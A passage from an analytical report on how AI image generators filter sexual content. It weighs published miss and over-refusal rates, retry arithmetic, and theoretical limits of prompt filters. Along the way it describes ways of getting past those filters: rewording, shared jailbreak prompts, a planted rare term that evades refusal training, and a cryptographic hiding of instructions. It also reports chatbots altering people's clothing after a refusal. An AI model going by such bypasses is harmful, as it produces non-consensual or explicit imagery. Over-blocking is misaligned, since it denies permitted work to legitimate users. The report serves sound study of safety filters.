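The evidence is weaker for sexual content. The gap was 0.90 points on the 681 culture-specific sexual prompts, but also 0.70 on the 313 sexual controls. Most of the gap may therefore arise because the regional judges generally score sexual scenes higher, with perhaps 0.2 points due to local meanings. The gap on culture-specific sexual prompts also varied by region, from about 0.2 in Europe to 1.4 in East Asia, and was statistically significant only in East Asia and the Middle East. Jang and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as a measure of how easily people in a region take offence. The gaps measure only how much a model's score changes when it receives local context.

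CuRSE-Bench also can't measure false positives, because its controls are harmful too. A judge that gave every sexual scene a high score would do well on it, even if it also blocked swimwear advertisements that nobody in the region minds. To measure false positives, researchers would need pictures that local people consider acceptable.

The researchers ran some of the prompts through the filters of five downloadable generators. On average, 96% of the culture-specific prompts and 88% of the controls got past both the prompt filter and the image filter, so most of the filters' weakness on this test has little to do with culture. Llama Guard 4, a text moderator, blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts (54%) than of the controls (51%).

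The Stable Diffusion checker blocked under 1% of the pictures made from Jang and colleagues' culture-specific prompts. With the same generator, it blocked 64% of the pictures made from the sexual prompts in an older test, MM-SafetyBench. Jang and colleagues deliberately kept nudity out of their scenes, so a nudity filter that passes them is working as designed. Some of the sexual harm they describe involves no visible body. In South Korea, for example, certain everyday objects and places have become associated with sexual crimes.

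The researchers chose scenes that would cause offence in one region but look unremarkable elsewhere. To block them, a service would need rules about their local meaning and would have to decide where each rule applies. Blocking a scene worldwide would prevent offence in that region but cause false positives in the others.

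## What developers measured in their own layered filters

A developer testing its own filters knows exactly what its policy forbids and, unlike outside researchers, can switch individual layers on and off. It also decides which results to publish. OpenAI has published several such tests, and in 2025 it reported both blocked benign prompts and missed explicit images.

### Both errors, with and without the chat model

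In March 2025, OpenAI published an addendum on the image generator built into the chat model GPT-4o. The company tested the safeguards on three sets of prompts. The first came from thousands of conversations in which red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to get forbidden pictures. OpenAI turned these conversations into an automatic test. The second was a set of thousands of artificial conversations that OpenAI generated to probe each part of its policy. The third was a set of text prompts meant to reflect real use.

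OpenAI scored each set twice, once with only the prompt and image filters and once with the chat model also able to refuse. Its scores are success rates, so the error rates in the table are 1 minus those scores.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content, red teamers (364 cases) | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
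| Erotic content, artificial (927 cases) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| All categories, red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| All categories, artificial | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| All categories, real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' erotic-content cases, letting the chat model refuse raised the safe score from 0.971 to 0.979 but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.912 to 0.884. If both scores cover all 364 cases, that would mean about three fewer forbidden pictures and ten more wrongful refusals. OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. The scores also can't be simple counts, because a set of only 25 cases about illicit activities has a score of 0.999, which 25 pass-or-fail verdicts could not produce.

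If the numbers are accurate, the chat model's refusals do more good than harm on these prompts if a forbidden erotic picture is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. On the artificial cases, the chat model made about eight wrongful refusals for each forbidden picture it prevented, although the published scores are rounded so coarsely that the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 17.

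These ratios measure only what the chat model adds to the two filters. The chat model probably also stops many forbidden requests that the filters would have caught anyway. The comparison leaves those out, so any layer would have a poor ratio if OpenAI added it last.

The chat model was much stricter about violence than about sex. On the red teamers' prompts for violent, abusive or hateful images, its refusals raised the over-refusal rate from 8.3% to 20.5% and cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8%. Erotic content must therefore account for less than half of the rise in over-refusal across all categories, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

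OpenAI also changed a rule that affects both errors. It had tried to prevent its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure, but it allowed the GPT-4o generator to depict adult public figures unless they opted out, and relied on its safeguards to stop erotic and other forbidden pictures. The old rule prohibited even harmless pictures of politicians, but it also meant that a sexual deepfake of one had to get past two prohibitions. Under the new rule, the filters have to distinguish harmless pictures of public figures from forbidden ones.

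### Why prompts from real use drew so few refusals

With every layer active, the over-refusal rate was 14.4% on the red teamers' prompts and 0.7% on the prompts meant to reflect real use. The safeguards were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts. Many of the red teamers' permitted requests, like OVERT's prompts, were probably close to what the policy forbids, while most everyday requests, such as one for a birthday card, are nowhere near it. In the bell-curve model, a single threshold produces both rates if permitted red-team prompts score on average about 1.4 standard deviations higher than permitted everyday prompts.

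The overall refusal rate can be low even if a few people are refused often. If 6% of permitted requests were near the limit, and the system refused 11.6% of those and none of the rest, the overall rate would be 0.7%. Someone who makes birthday cards would never be refused, while a medical illustrator, whose requests nearly all concern bodies, might have one request in nine refused. The real-use results don't show how concentrated refusals were, because OpenAI didn't break them down by subject.

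The real-use prompts also led to more unsafe output than the red teamers' prompts (6.8% against 2.9%), which is odd because the real-use prompts were supposed to be typical of ordinary users. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but everyday wording may lower the filters' scores for both permitted and forbidden requests. At an unchanged threshold, the filters would then wrongly block fewer permitted requests and miss more forbidden ones, as happened here.

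The test set probably contained more risky requests than everyday traffic does, because OpenAI chose examples "from across different safety categories" and it is unlikely that nearly 7% of all ChatGPT pictures broke the rules. If so, the over-refusal rate in everyday traffic may have been lower than 0.7%. On the prompts in this set, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 0.3 percentage points and raised over-refusal by the same amount, a far better trade-off than on the red-team prompts.

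### Both errors for video

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) explains the two scores more clearly, though it covers a video generator, so its figures don't carry over directly to still images. OpenAI ran thousands of red-team prompts through a version of Sora 2 without the usual refusals, graded the resulting videos, and checked which ones its production filters would block. The safe score is therefore recall, the share of prohibited videos that the filters would block, and the other score is the share of permitted videos that they would let through.

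For adult nudity and sexual content without a real person's likeness, the filters missed 4.0% of forbidden videos and blocked 3.8% of permitted ones. With a real person's likeness, they missed 1.6% and wrongly blocked 2.4%. A stricter threshold for real people can't alone explain why both error rates were lower. In the bell-curve model, permitted and forbidden videos are about 3.5 standard deviations apart without a likeness and 4.1 with one. OpenAI applies additional classifiers to videos of real people, which may separate the two groups better, but the test videos of real people may also have been easier to judge.

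OpenAI also relied on consent for videos of real people. When it launched Sora 2, it didn't allow users to generate videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through cameo, a feature that lets users control their likeness. This policy is stricter than the one for still images from GPT-4o. It also blocks a good deal of harmless satire. The over-refusal score wouldn't include those blocks as errors because the policy forbids such videos.

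OpenAI set stricter thresholds for videos that appear in Sora's social feed. That makes sense because an explicit video that the filter misses can reach many strangers there, while wrongly blocking a permitted video may only keep it from spreading.

The published scores may be somewhat too high. OpenAI used what it learned from red teaming to tune its prompt filters, word lists and thresholds, and the test prompts also came from red teaming. If OpenAI tuned and tested the filters on the same prompts, the filters would do worse on new ones.

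### How much a second filter catches

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI measured the prompt filter and the image filter separately. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category, including sexual content, and generated 3,112 pictures in the standard "instant" mode. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 (22.0%) broke the rules. In the same test in thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can use tools to improve the picture, 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the rules.

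The table shows which filters would have caught these violating pictures.

| Caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Image filter only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt filter only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image filter alone caught 87.3% of the violating pictures and the prompt filter alone caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. Adding the prompt filter to the image filter cut misses from 87 to 27.

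If the two filters' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 2.9% of the pictures (12.7% of 22.8%), or 20 of the 685. Both missed 27, so pictures that one filter missed were somewhat harder for the other. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence that the misses are related is weak. In thinking mode, both filters missed 12.5% of the pictures, close to the 12.0% expected if their misses were unrelated.

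One would expect this from filters that examine different things, unlike Karne's chat monitors, which all examined text. But adjusting the image filter's threshold to block more pictures might have done nearly as much as adding the prompt filter, as happened with Karne's best monitor. Nobody can make that comparison with OpenAI's figures, because the company didn't report how many permitted pictures each filter would have blocked.

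OpenAI's overall measure, "safe output", is the share of pictures that either had permitted content or were blocked by the filters, so it does not account for wrongful blocks. Instant mode scored 99.1% and thinking mode 99.2%. Without the filters, they would have scored 78.0% and 93.3%.

True recall may be lower than the published figures, because a picture was counted only if the grading model classified it as a violation. OpenAI built both the grader and the filters, and if both miss the same kinds of picture, those misses don't appear in the results.

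### Safe completion

The filters caught 87.5% of violating pictures in thinking mode and 96.1% in instant mode. But about the same number got through for every 1,000 pictures generated (8.4 in thinking mode and 8.7 in instant mode), because the model produced far fewer violating pictures in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes this reduction to safe completion, which trains the model to answer a forbidden request with a permitted picture.

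Safe completion can lower the filters' recall even if the filters stay the same, because it removes the violations that are easiest to catch. Suppose that 1,000 prompts produce 220 violating pictures in instant mode, 200 of them obvious and 20 subtle. The filters catch 199 of the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones, so recall is 96% and 9 pictures get through. Now suppose that in thinking mode the model draws something permitted in place of 153 of the obvious violations, but none of the subtle ones. The same filters catch about 59 of the remaining 67 violations (47 obvious and 20 subtle), so recall falls to 88%, although the number that get through barely changes, from 9 to 8.

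The split into obvious and subtle pictures is invented, but the results closely match OpenAI's. If something like this happened, safe completion mostly prevented pictures that the filters would have blocked anyway, and few that they would have missed. For every 1,000 pictures generated, the filters had to stop about 211 violating ones in instant mode and 58 in thinking mode. Having fewer blocks still helps users, because a careless request then produces a usable picture instead of an error message.

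However, the prompt filter runs before the generator, so it can block a request that the generator would have answered safely. Per 1,000 pictures generated, it flagged the prompts behind 170 violating pictures in instant mode but only 32 in thinking mode. OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, so if the filter judges a given prompt the same way in each, at least 138 of every 1,000 attempts in thinking mode produced a permitted picture from a flagged prompt. This estimate is rough because OpenAI ran some prompts more often than others in thinking mode. Dropping the prompt filter would let users have those pictures, but it would also raise misses in thinking mode from 58 to 107.

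Safe completion can also cause false positives that don't appear in a count of refusals. For example, an art student might request a life drawing that the rules allow and get a clothed figure instead. OpenAI's test used only prompts designed to break the rules, so it didn't measure how often thinking mode tones down permitted requests.

### Sexual prompts in Images 2.5

The results for Images 2.0 combine all categories of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for sexual content separately in its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison.

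| Sexual prompts | Safe picture made | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst showed violating pictures a quarter as often as Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in this rate is statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 193 sexual prompts in which Images 2.0 showed four violating pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one. With counts this small, Sunburst's true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 2.9%, and Images 2.0's could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.2%.

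No new model could have shown a statistically significant improvement in this evaluation, because Images 2.0 had only four failures to fix. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. If Sunburst had shown no violating pictures, it would have differed from Images 2.0 on four prompts, all in its favour. Two equally good systems that differed on four prompts would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, well above the usual limit of one in 20. Getting below that limit takes at least six differences in the same direction.

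Blocking matters much more for sexual prompts than for other prompts. With Sunburst, only about 10% of sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, compared with 77% of all prompts and 88% of hate prompts. The sexual prompts may have been more direct, or the prompt filter may have stopped most of them before the generator made anything. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have led to a violating picture, Sunburst's filters had a recall of 99.4% on sexual prompts and about 95% overall. Because the filters blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, even a small loss of recall would let many more violating pictures through.

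OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Both describe a shift towards evaluating the risk of harmful output, which may explain the omission. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a newer system is better at separating permitted from forbidden pictures or just stricter. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, a model released on November 4, 2026. Its one-line description mentions safety evaluations and safeguards but not over-refusal.

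Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists "unjustified refusals" as −10.4% relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's rates because it is only the change between two models, not how often either one refuses. It also covers text answers rather than images.

### Settings that developers can change

Businesses that build an image generator into their own products can often choose how strict its filters are. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes a moderation setting with two values. The default, "auto", limits some kinds of content that may be unsuitable for younger users, and "low" filters less. With either value, OpenAI filters every prompt and picture under its content policy. The company already offered the setting with gpt-image-1, which has the same safeguards as the GPT-4o generator.

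Google's Imagen has three main safety filter levels. The strictest blocks images rated low or higher for potential harm, the default blocks those rated medium or higher, and the loosest blocks only those rated high. Google Cloud warns that the loosest level might increase objectionable content. The documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists a fourth level that turns off all "optional" safety filters, which implies that other filters stay on.

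Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes a moderation scale from 0, the strictest, to 5, with a default of 2. FLUX1.1 Pro's 62% refusal rate in OVERT came from the strictest setting, so the default would probably refuse fewer of the same prompts but miss more explicit images. The company also warns that vague or ambiguous prompts are more likely to trigger its filters, so a short, innocent request may be blocked more often than one that describes the picture clearly.

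OpenAI's and Google's guides explain whether each setting makes the filter stricter or looser but give no error rates. A swimwear shop that changes from "auto" to "low" can expect fewer wrongful blocks, but it would have to test both settings on its own prompts to learn how many fewer, and how many more prohibited images would get through.

The services give developers some information for such a test. When OpenAI blocks a request, its error message may name the stage (the input or the finished picture) and a broad category such as "sexual", but it never includes a score. Google and Black Forest Labs also distinguish a blocked input from a blocked picture, and Black Forest Labs doesn't charge for a blocked input. A shop can use this to find out whether most of its blocks come from the wording of its requests or from the finished pictures. Clearer wording is likely to solve the problem only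 in the first case.

Google Cloud returns no rounded scores for an image it blocks, and it doesn't disclose the scores of some sensitive filters at all. A developer therefore can't tell whether a wrongly blocked anatomy drawing scored just over the threshold, where a looser setting might help, or far above it. Google calculates a health score but doesn't filter on it, so such a drawing won't be blocked just for being about health, but it can still be blocked for a high sexual content score.

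## Rewording and repeated attempts

Developers' tests usually score each prompt once, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again in different words. This limits what a service can achieve by moving a prompt filter's threshold, for the following reasons:

1. Many wordings can lead to the same picture.
2. A prompt filter scores the wording, so different wordings of one request get different scores.
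3. A user whose request fails can try another wording.
4. The filter therefore stops a persistent user only if it blocks every wording that user tries, including the one with the lowest score.

In the bell-curve model, permitted requests score 0 on average and forbidden ones score 2. If the scores of 20 wordings of one forbidden request vary independently around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score will average about 0.13. A threshold low enough to block a request with that score would also block about 45% of permitted requests.

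The result depends on how much the score varies between wordings. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the lowest of the 20 scores would average about 1.53, and a filter with a threshold of 1 would still catch it. Making a filter less sensitive to wording can therefore help more against persistent users than making it stricter.

### How far the premises hold

There is good evidence that many wordings can produce the same kind of picture. In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, nearly half of the sexually explicit pictures came from prompts that human raters considered safe. But rewording a prompt often changes the picture along with the filter's score. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword benign prompts, only about two-thirds of the new versions kept the original meaning. Someone who wants one particular picture therefore has fewer usable wordings than someone who would accept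 any explicit picture.

The score depends less on wording when a language model reads the whole prompt than when the filter is a word list, but even current systems don't reliably recognise reworded requests. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a test that the Guardian published in October 2026, in which a reporter asked chat assistants to remove a headscarf from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Google's Gemini refused, citing consent, but produced a picture of her with her hair uncovered after the reporter reworded the request. The same happened with a Sikh man's turban. Neither edit involved nudity, so the test is weak evidence of how well Gemini's sexual-content filters handle rewording.

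A language model may also fail to recognise a request because it can't predict what picture the words will produce. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-5 draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe them in text. The descriptions failed 45% of the items on a checklist of each poster's details, and the drawings about 6%. The researchers also trained two open models to draw 600 portraits of fictional people, each with an invented name. Given a name, the models usually drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but their written descriptions of these features were little better than guesses.

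A check that relies on a generator's own language component may miss a prompt for something the generator can draw but the language component can't describe.

### An experiment with a harmless stand-in

Aerni and colleagues tested this possibility with pictures of feet, which stood in for forbidden content. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that produces both text and pictures, in two stages.

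In the first stage, they used 50 photographs to teach the model that a rare expression, which returns fewer than ten results in a Google search, means feet. In the second stage, they trained the model to refuse requests for feet. This training used only text, with 110 requests for feet, some deliberately misspelled, and 110 harmless requests that the model should accept. The setup imitates a developer who doesn't train the model to refuse a term in the training data because they have never heard of it.

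The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and gave each of the three resulting models four prompts, 512 times each. Two prompts used the plain word and two used the rare expression. On average, the models refused the plain word 89% of the time and the rare expression 24% of the time. They never refused prompts for other objects, so the refusal training hadn't made them overcautious in general.

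The 24% average combines very different results. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. With only three training runs, it is hard to say which result is typical. After the refusal training, the models could still draw recognisable feet when the researchers made them draw without first deciding whether to refuse.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse one wording but not another for the same thing. It can't show how common such gaps are in commercial systems, because the researchers planted the association themselves. It also tested refusals by the generator's own language component, with no separate prompt or image filter. An image filter that recognised feet would have been equally likely to catch them whatever the user typed.

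### The arithmetic of trying again

If a filter misses a share m of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a filter misses 4% of attempts to generate explicit images, a user who tries 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). The chance reaches 50% at 17 attempts.

| Miss rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
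|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 56% | 98% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 18% |

If a filter misses 4% of explicit images, the service would have to cut the miss rate per attempt to about 0.2% to keep a user who makes 20 attempts to a 4% chance of getting one through. In the bell-curve model with averages 2 standard deviations apart, doing this by changing only the threshold would raise wrongful blocks from 40% of permitted requests to 81%. For a better filter, with averages 4 standard deviations apart, wrongful blocks would still rise about tenfold, from 1.2% to 13%.

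A miss rate of 4% is close to what OpenAI measured for its two filters together in Images 2.0's instant mode. However, an attempt can also fail because the generator draws something harmless. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 Sunburst, only about 0.5% of the sexual prompts resulted in a violating image. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 10%. But OpenAI wrote its test prompts in advance, and a user who adapts to each refusal might succeed more often.

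### Whether attempts are independent

The retry calculation can greatly overstate the risk if the filter blocks the same requests every time. For example, if one forbidden request in ten has a 40% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other nine have no chance, the average miss rate is still 4%. But after 20 attempts only about 10% of users have succeeded, instead of the 56% expected if every request had a 4% chance each time. Further attempts make almost no difference, because the remaining requests are always blocked.

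In the feet experiment, two of the models accepted the rare expression in all 1,024 trials, so repeating the request would have made no difference. The third model refused it about 72% of the time. The researchers used its two rare-expression prompts equally often, so the model must have sometimes refused and sometimes accepted at least one of them. A user of that model could have succeeded by sending the same words again.

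Dependence between attempts can also favour the user. People learn from refusals, so a later wording may have a better chance than the first. They can also share wordings that work, so the next person may need only one attempt. The same wording may also work on more than one service. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that a prompt which had produced graphic sexual and violent pictures in ChatGPT also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Mindgard, the security company that found this, said the prompt never explicitly requested such content.

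A developer can block a prompt it knows about, but other wordings may still work. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries a June 2026 BBC report about an earlier ChatGPT flaw that allowed nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but Mindgard's researchers said another approach still worked and showed the BBC a new picture. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, called the situation a "cat-and-mouse game".

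Kern's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026), an article on the Swiss news site watson, reports that in October 2026 researchers again got nude pictures past OpenAI's and Google's filters. A successful attempt proves that a filter has a gap, but estimating the miss rate also requires the number of failed attempts.

### What an image filter adds

An image filter scores the picture, so a reworded prompt has to get past the prompt filter and also produce a picture that the image filter misses. This is the best answer to the argument that users can defeat the filters by rewording, which assumes that the whole system judges only words.

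An image filter doesn't remove the effect of repeated attempts. Each attempt usually produces a new picture with a new score, so the chance that at least one explicit image gets through rises with the number of attempts. The wording of a prompt can also add other content to the picture, which can lower the filter's score. This is called prompt dilution.

However, the explicit pictures that an image filter misses are probably more likely than other explicit pictures to be borderline, or to have the sexual content in a small part of the frame. A persistent user may therefore end up with something milder than they wanted. That counts as a success for the user in the retry sum, although the harm may be smaller. This is less reassuring if the picture shows a real person.

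### Limits on the number of tries

A service can also stop a user from trying again. With a miss rate of 4%, allowing only five attempts reduces the user's chance of success from 56% to 18%. If the service suspends an account at the third block, a user who makes only forbidden requests has about a 12% chance of getting a picture before the suspension, because at least one of the first three attempts must pass.

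Filters also block some permitted requests, so such a rule would suspend some innocent users. With a false-positive rate of 2%, an innocent user who makes 100 requests has a 32% chance of at least three blocks. At 0.7%, the over-refusal rate that OpenAI measured on prompts meant to reflect real use, the chance is about 3%. But filters block a medical illustrator's requests far more often, so the illustrator might lose an account within days. A service could suspend fewer innocent users by counting only blocks with very high scores, or by having a person review an account before suspending it.

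A strict cap on retries would also stop some innocent users from getting past a wrongful block by rewording their request. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of permitted requests and attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks both a permitted request and one rewording of it is only 1%.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue for this general approach in *LLM Censorship*. They treat controlling a model's output as a security problem that better classifiers alone can't solve, and recommend established measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Their own scheme controls which tools and data an untrusted input can reach, so it supports account limits only in principle. Account limits also can't stop people from sharing wordings that get past a filter, and they don't apply to a generator that someone downloads and runs at home.

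### Theoretical limits on filters

Glukhov and colleagues also give three theoretical reasons why filters can't be perfect. All three concern language models and apply to image services to different degrees.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't always tell what a prompt will lead to if the prompt contains instructions that work like a program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, although predicting what a program will do is difficult in practice too.

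This argument fits simple image generators poorly, because a request for a picture usually isn't a program, but it fits newer systems somewhat better. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, thinking mode can bring in live web search data before it makes the final picture. The user's words then don't fully determine what the generator receives, so a filter that reads only those words has to predict the result of several further steps. An image filter doesn't have to, because it runs after those steps.

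Another argument, from Glukhov and colleagues, is that a filter on a model's output has to permit everything or nothing to be consistent. They assume that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of a text, such as encryption, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can undo. They also assume that a forbidden text stays forbidden after a transformation that the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, any text that looks harmless could be a transformed version of a forbidden one, and the filter can't rule this out.

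This result barely applies to today's image services. It requires a model that follows arbitrary instructions exactly, while image generators reproduce details only approximately. It also covers only filters that judge the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to a filter that considers the input and output together, as OpenAI's current image filter does.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can combine several permitted outputs into a forbidden one. A filter that judges each output separately cannot detect this, however accurate it is. But the user needs to know how the parts fit together, which they note can be demanding. To assemble a picture this way, the user also has to do some of the work without the generator.

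Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, a prompt filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve.

In the puzzle they use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. The puzzle's maker chose n as the product of two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. For example, let n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. The solver's five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Squaring five times is the same as raising 2 to the power 2⁵, or 32. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can replace the exponent 32 with 12, its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) =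 20. Since 2¹² leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33, the maker gets the same answer. With realistic numbers, the maker needs only a short calculation even if the solver needs billions of squarings, and cryptographers assume that the solver can't speed this up by using more computers.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful instruction using a puzzle's answer as the key, then hide the encrypted instruction in the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. They define a model that recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that can't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

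The assumption that the filter is faster than the model is realistic, since a service wants to screen prompts with little computation. The model is much less realistic, because Ball and colleagues designed it to decode hidden instructions. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that in cryptography, weaknesses that first seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. They also prove versions of the result in which even much slower filters fail, but these assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. That is a strange assumption to make about a company that trains its own generator and wants the filter to work.

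The theorem shows that no outside prompt filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. It doesn't give a miss rate for any actual filter, and a service could still have excellent recall on real traffic. The feet experiment shows the same weakness without cryptography.

Some services rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting can also fail if a hidden signal in the prompt survives it. Their proof depends on a watermark (a hidden mark in a text) that resists the kinds of edits the filter makes, and they say that no one has yet achieved a fully provable watermark of this kind.

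They also prove that output filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model. But this result concerns harm that is difficult to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to construct when harm is easy to judge from the output. "Trivial" is too strong for sexual images, because real image filters often make mistakes. But those mistakes don't come from cryptographic hardness, so a better filter can reduce them.

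## Reports from services in public use

Users and journalists find filter errors that no researcher set out to measure. A forum complaint or a newspaper's test can show that an error happens, what it looks like, and sometimes which filter made it, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the requests that were handled correctly. Even an excellent filter can draw many complaints if enough people use it. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a filter that wrongly blocked one request in a million would still produce about 4,000 wrongful blocks a week.

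Public reports probably understate how often filters miss explicit images. A user who wanted an explicit image and got one has no reason to complain, and the person shown in it may never see it. The exception is when the images themselves are public, as they were on the social network X in January 2026.

### Complaints from developers

In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described asking the model gpt-image-2 for six pictures of a gothic-themed aerobics show with two hosts in leotards. The developer had chosen "low", the less strict moderation setting, and the prompt specified a non-sexual picture. OpenAI returned only an error message that listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the prompt filter had accepted the request and the image filter had rejected the result. The same prompt produced a picture in ChatGPT.

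Another developer in the thread had similar trouble with prompts for a woman getting ready for a party and for two women whispering secrets. This developer had also seen ChatGPT make pictures that the programming interface refused. A third developer, who uses only the programming interface, hadn't run into the problem.

The comparison with ChatGPT makes this thread more useful than most complaints, because the developers used the same prompts and changed only how they submitted them. The results may differ because ChatGPT uses a higher threshold, because its chat model expands a short prompt into a description of a tamer picture, or because its image filter receives more of the context. Chance is a weaker explanation. If the filter judged the six pictures separately and had an even chance of blocking each, it would block all six only 1.6% of the time. But people post their worst cases, so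 even unlikely failures will eventually appear on a forum.

Cheng and colleagues found that the older DALL·E 3 refused benign sexual-content prompts at nearly the same rate on the website and through the interface, so the gap, if it is real, may be new.

The developer also never saw the six blocked pictures. The generator may have drawn the hosts in more revealing clothes than the prompt asked for, as DALL·E 3 sometimes did with women. If so, the image filter may have been right to block them. Users usually can't tell whether a block at the final stage was a mistake, even when they know their request was innocent.

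Some reports of over-blocking turn out to have another main cause. In *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, a developer complained that an app under development couldn't use most of the pictures ChatGPT had made for it, including burgers, fries and a map, and blamed moderation. After investigating further, the developer concluded that the main cause was ChatGPT's agent, which kept moving the files into the wrong folders. The 90% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of over-refusal.

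### Hijabs and dresses

Journalists' tests can also show which edits a service permits. In the Guardian's October 2026 test, as described by SmarterArticles, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok both removed a hijab from a picture of a woman but declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports the same contrast but mentions refusals of only "some requests" to remove dresses, so the chatbots may not always refuse.

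ChatGPT said that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress would expose the body. A chat model's account of its own refusal is poor evidence of how the filters work, but this one fits a rule about nudity. Grok refused to remove the dress but offered a "less explicit version" in which the woman might wear underwear, which resembles safe completion. If the picture had been a photograph of a stranger, this version would still have sexualised her without her consent.

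The hijab edits may not count as misses under the companies' own rules. OpenAI and Google both prohibit intimate content made without consent, but that doesn't obviously cover showing someone's hair. Both also have broader rules, including bans on harassment and on violating other people's privacy, that could cover such an edit to a photograph of a real person. Gemini first refused, citing consent, which suggests that it sometimes applies a rule broader than one about nudity.

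Lowering the threshold wouldn't change this, because a filter that scores nudity should give uncovered hair a score near zero, and a threshold low enough to block that would block nearly every portrait. To stop such edits, a service would need a new rule, and it would have to decide where the rule applies, because ideas of what is indecent differ by culture. The rule would also wrongly block some edits, such as a woman's edit of her own portrait or a costume designer's work on a film still.

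The woman in the Guardian's picture was AI-generated, so the test measured the assistants' judgement, not harm to a real person. Other evidence shows people making such edits to real photographs. WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok had made between 6 and 9 January 2026. According to SmarterArticles, users had religious or cultural clothing removed from a woman or added to her in about 5% of them. That is about 25 images, so the true share at the time was probably between 3% and 7%. In September, a French politician posted a photograph of an unknown woman after AI had been used to replace her headscarf and long dress. Another member of parliament filed a criminal complaint, partly under a French provision on using an algorithm to alter a real person's image without authorisation.

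### Grok's pictures of real people

Users on X can reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to alter it. In January 2026 the account posted the altered images publicly, so outsiders could count them, which they can't do for images made with ChatGPT or Gemini.

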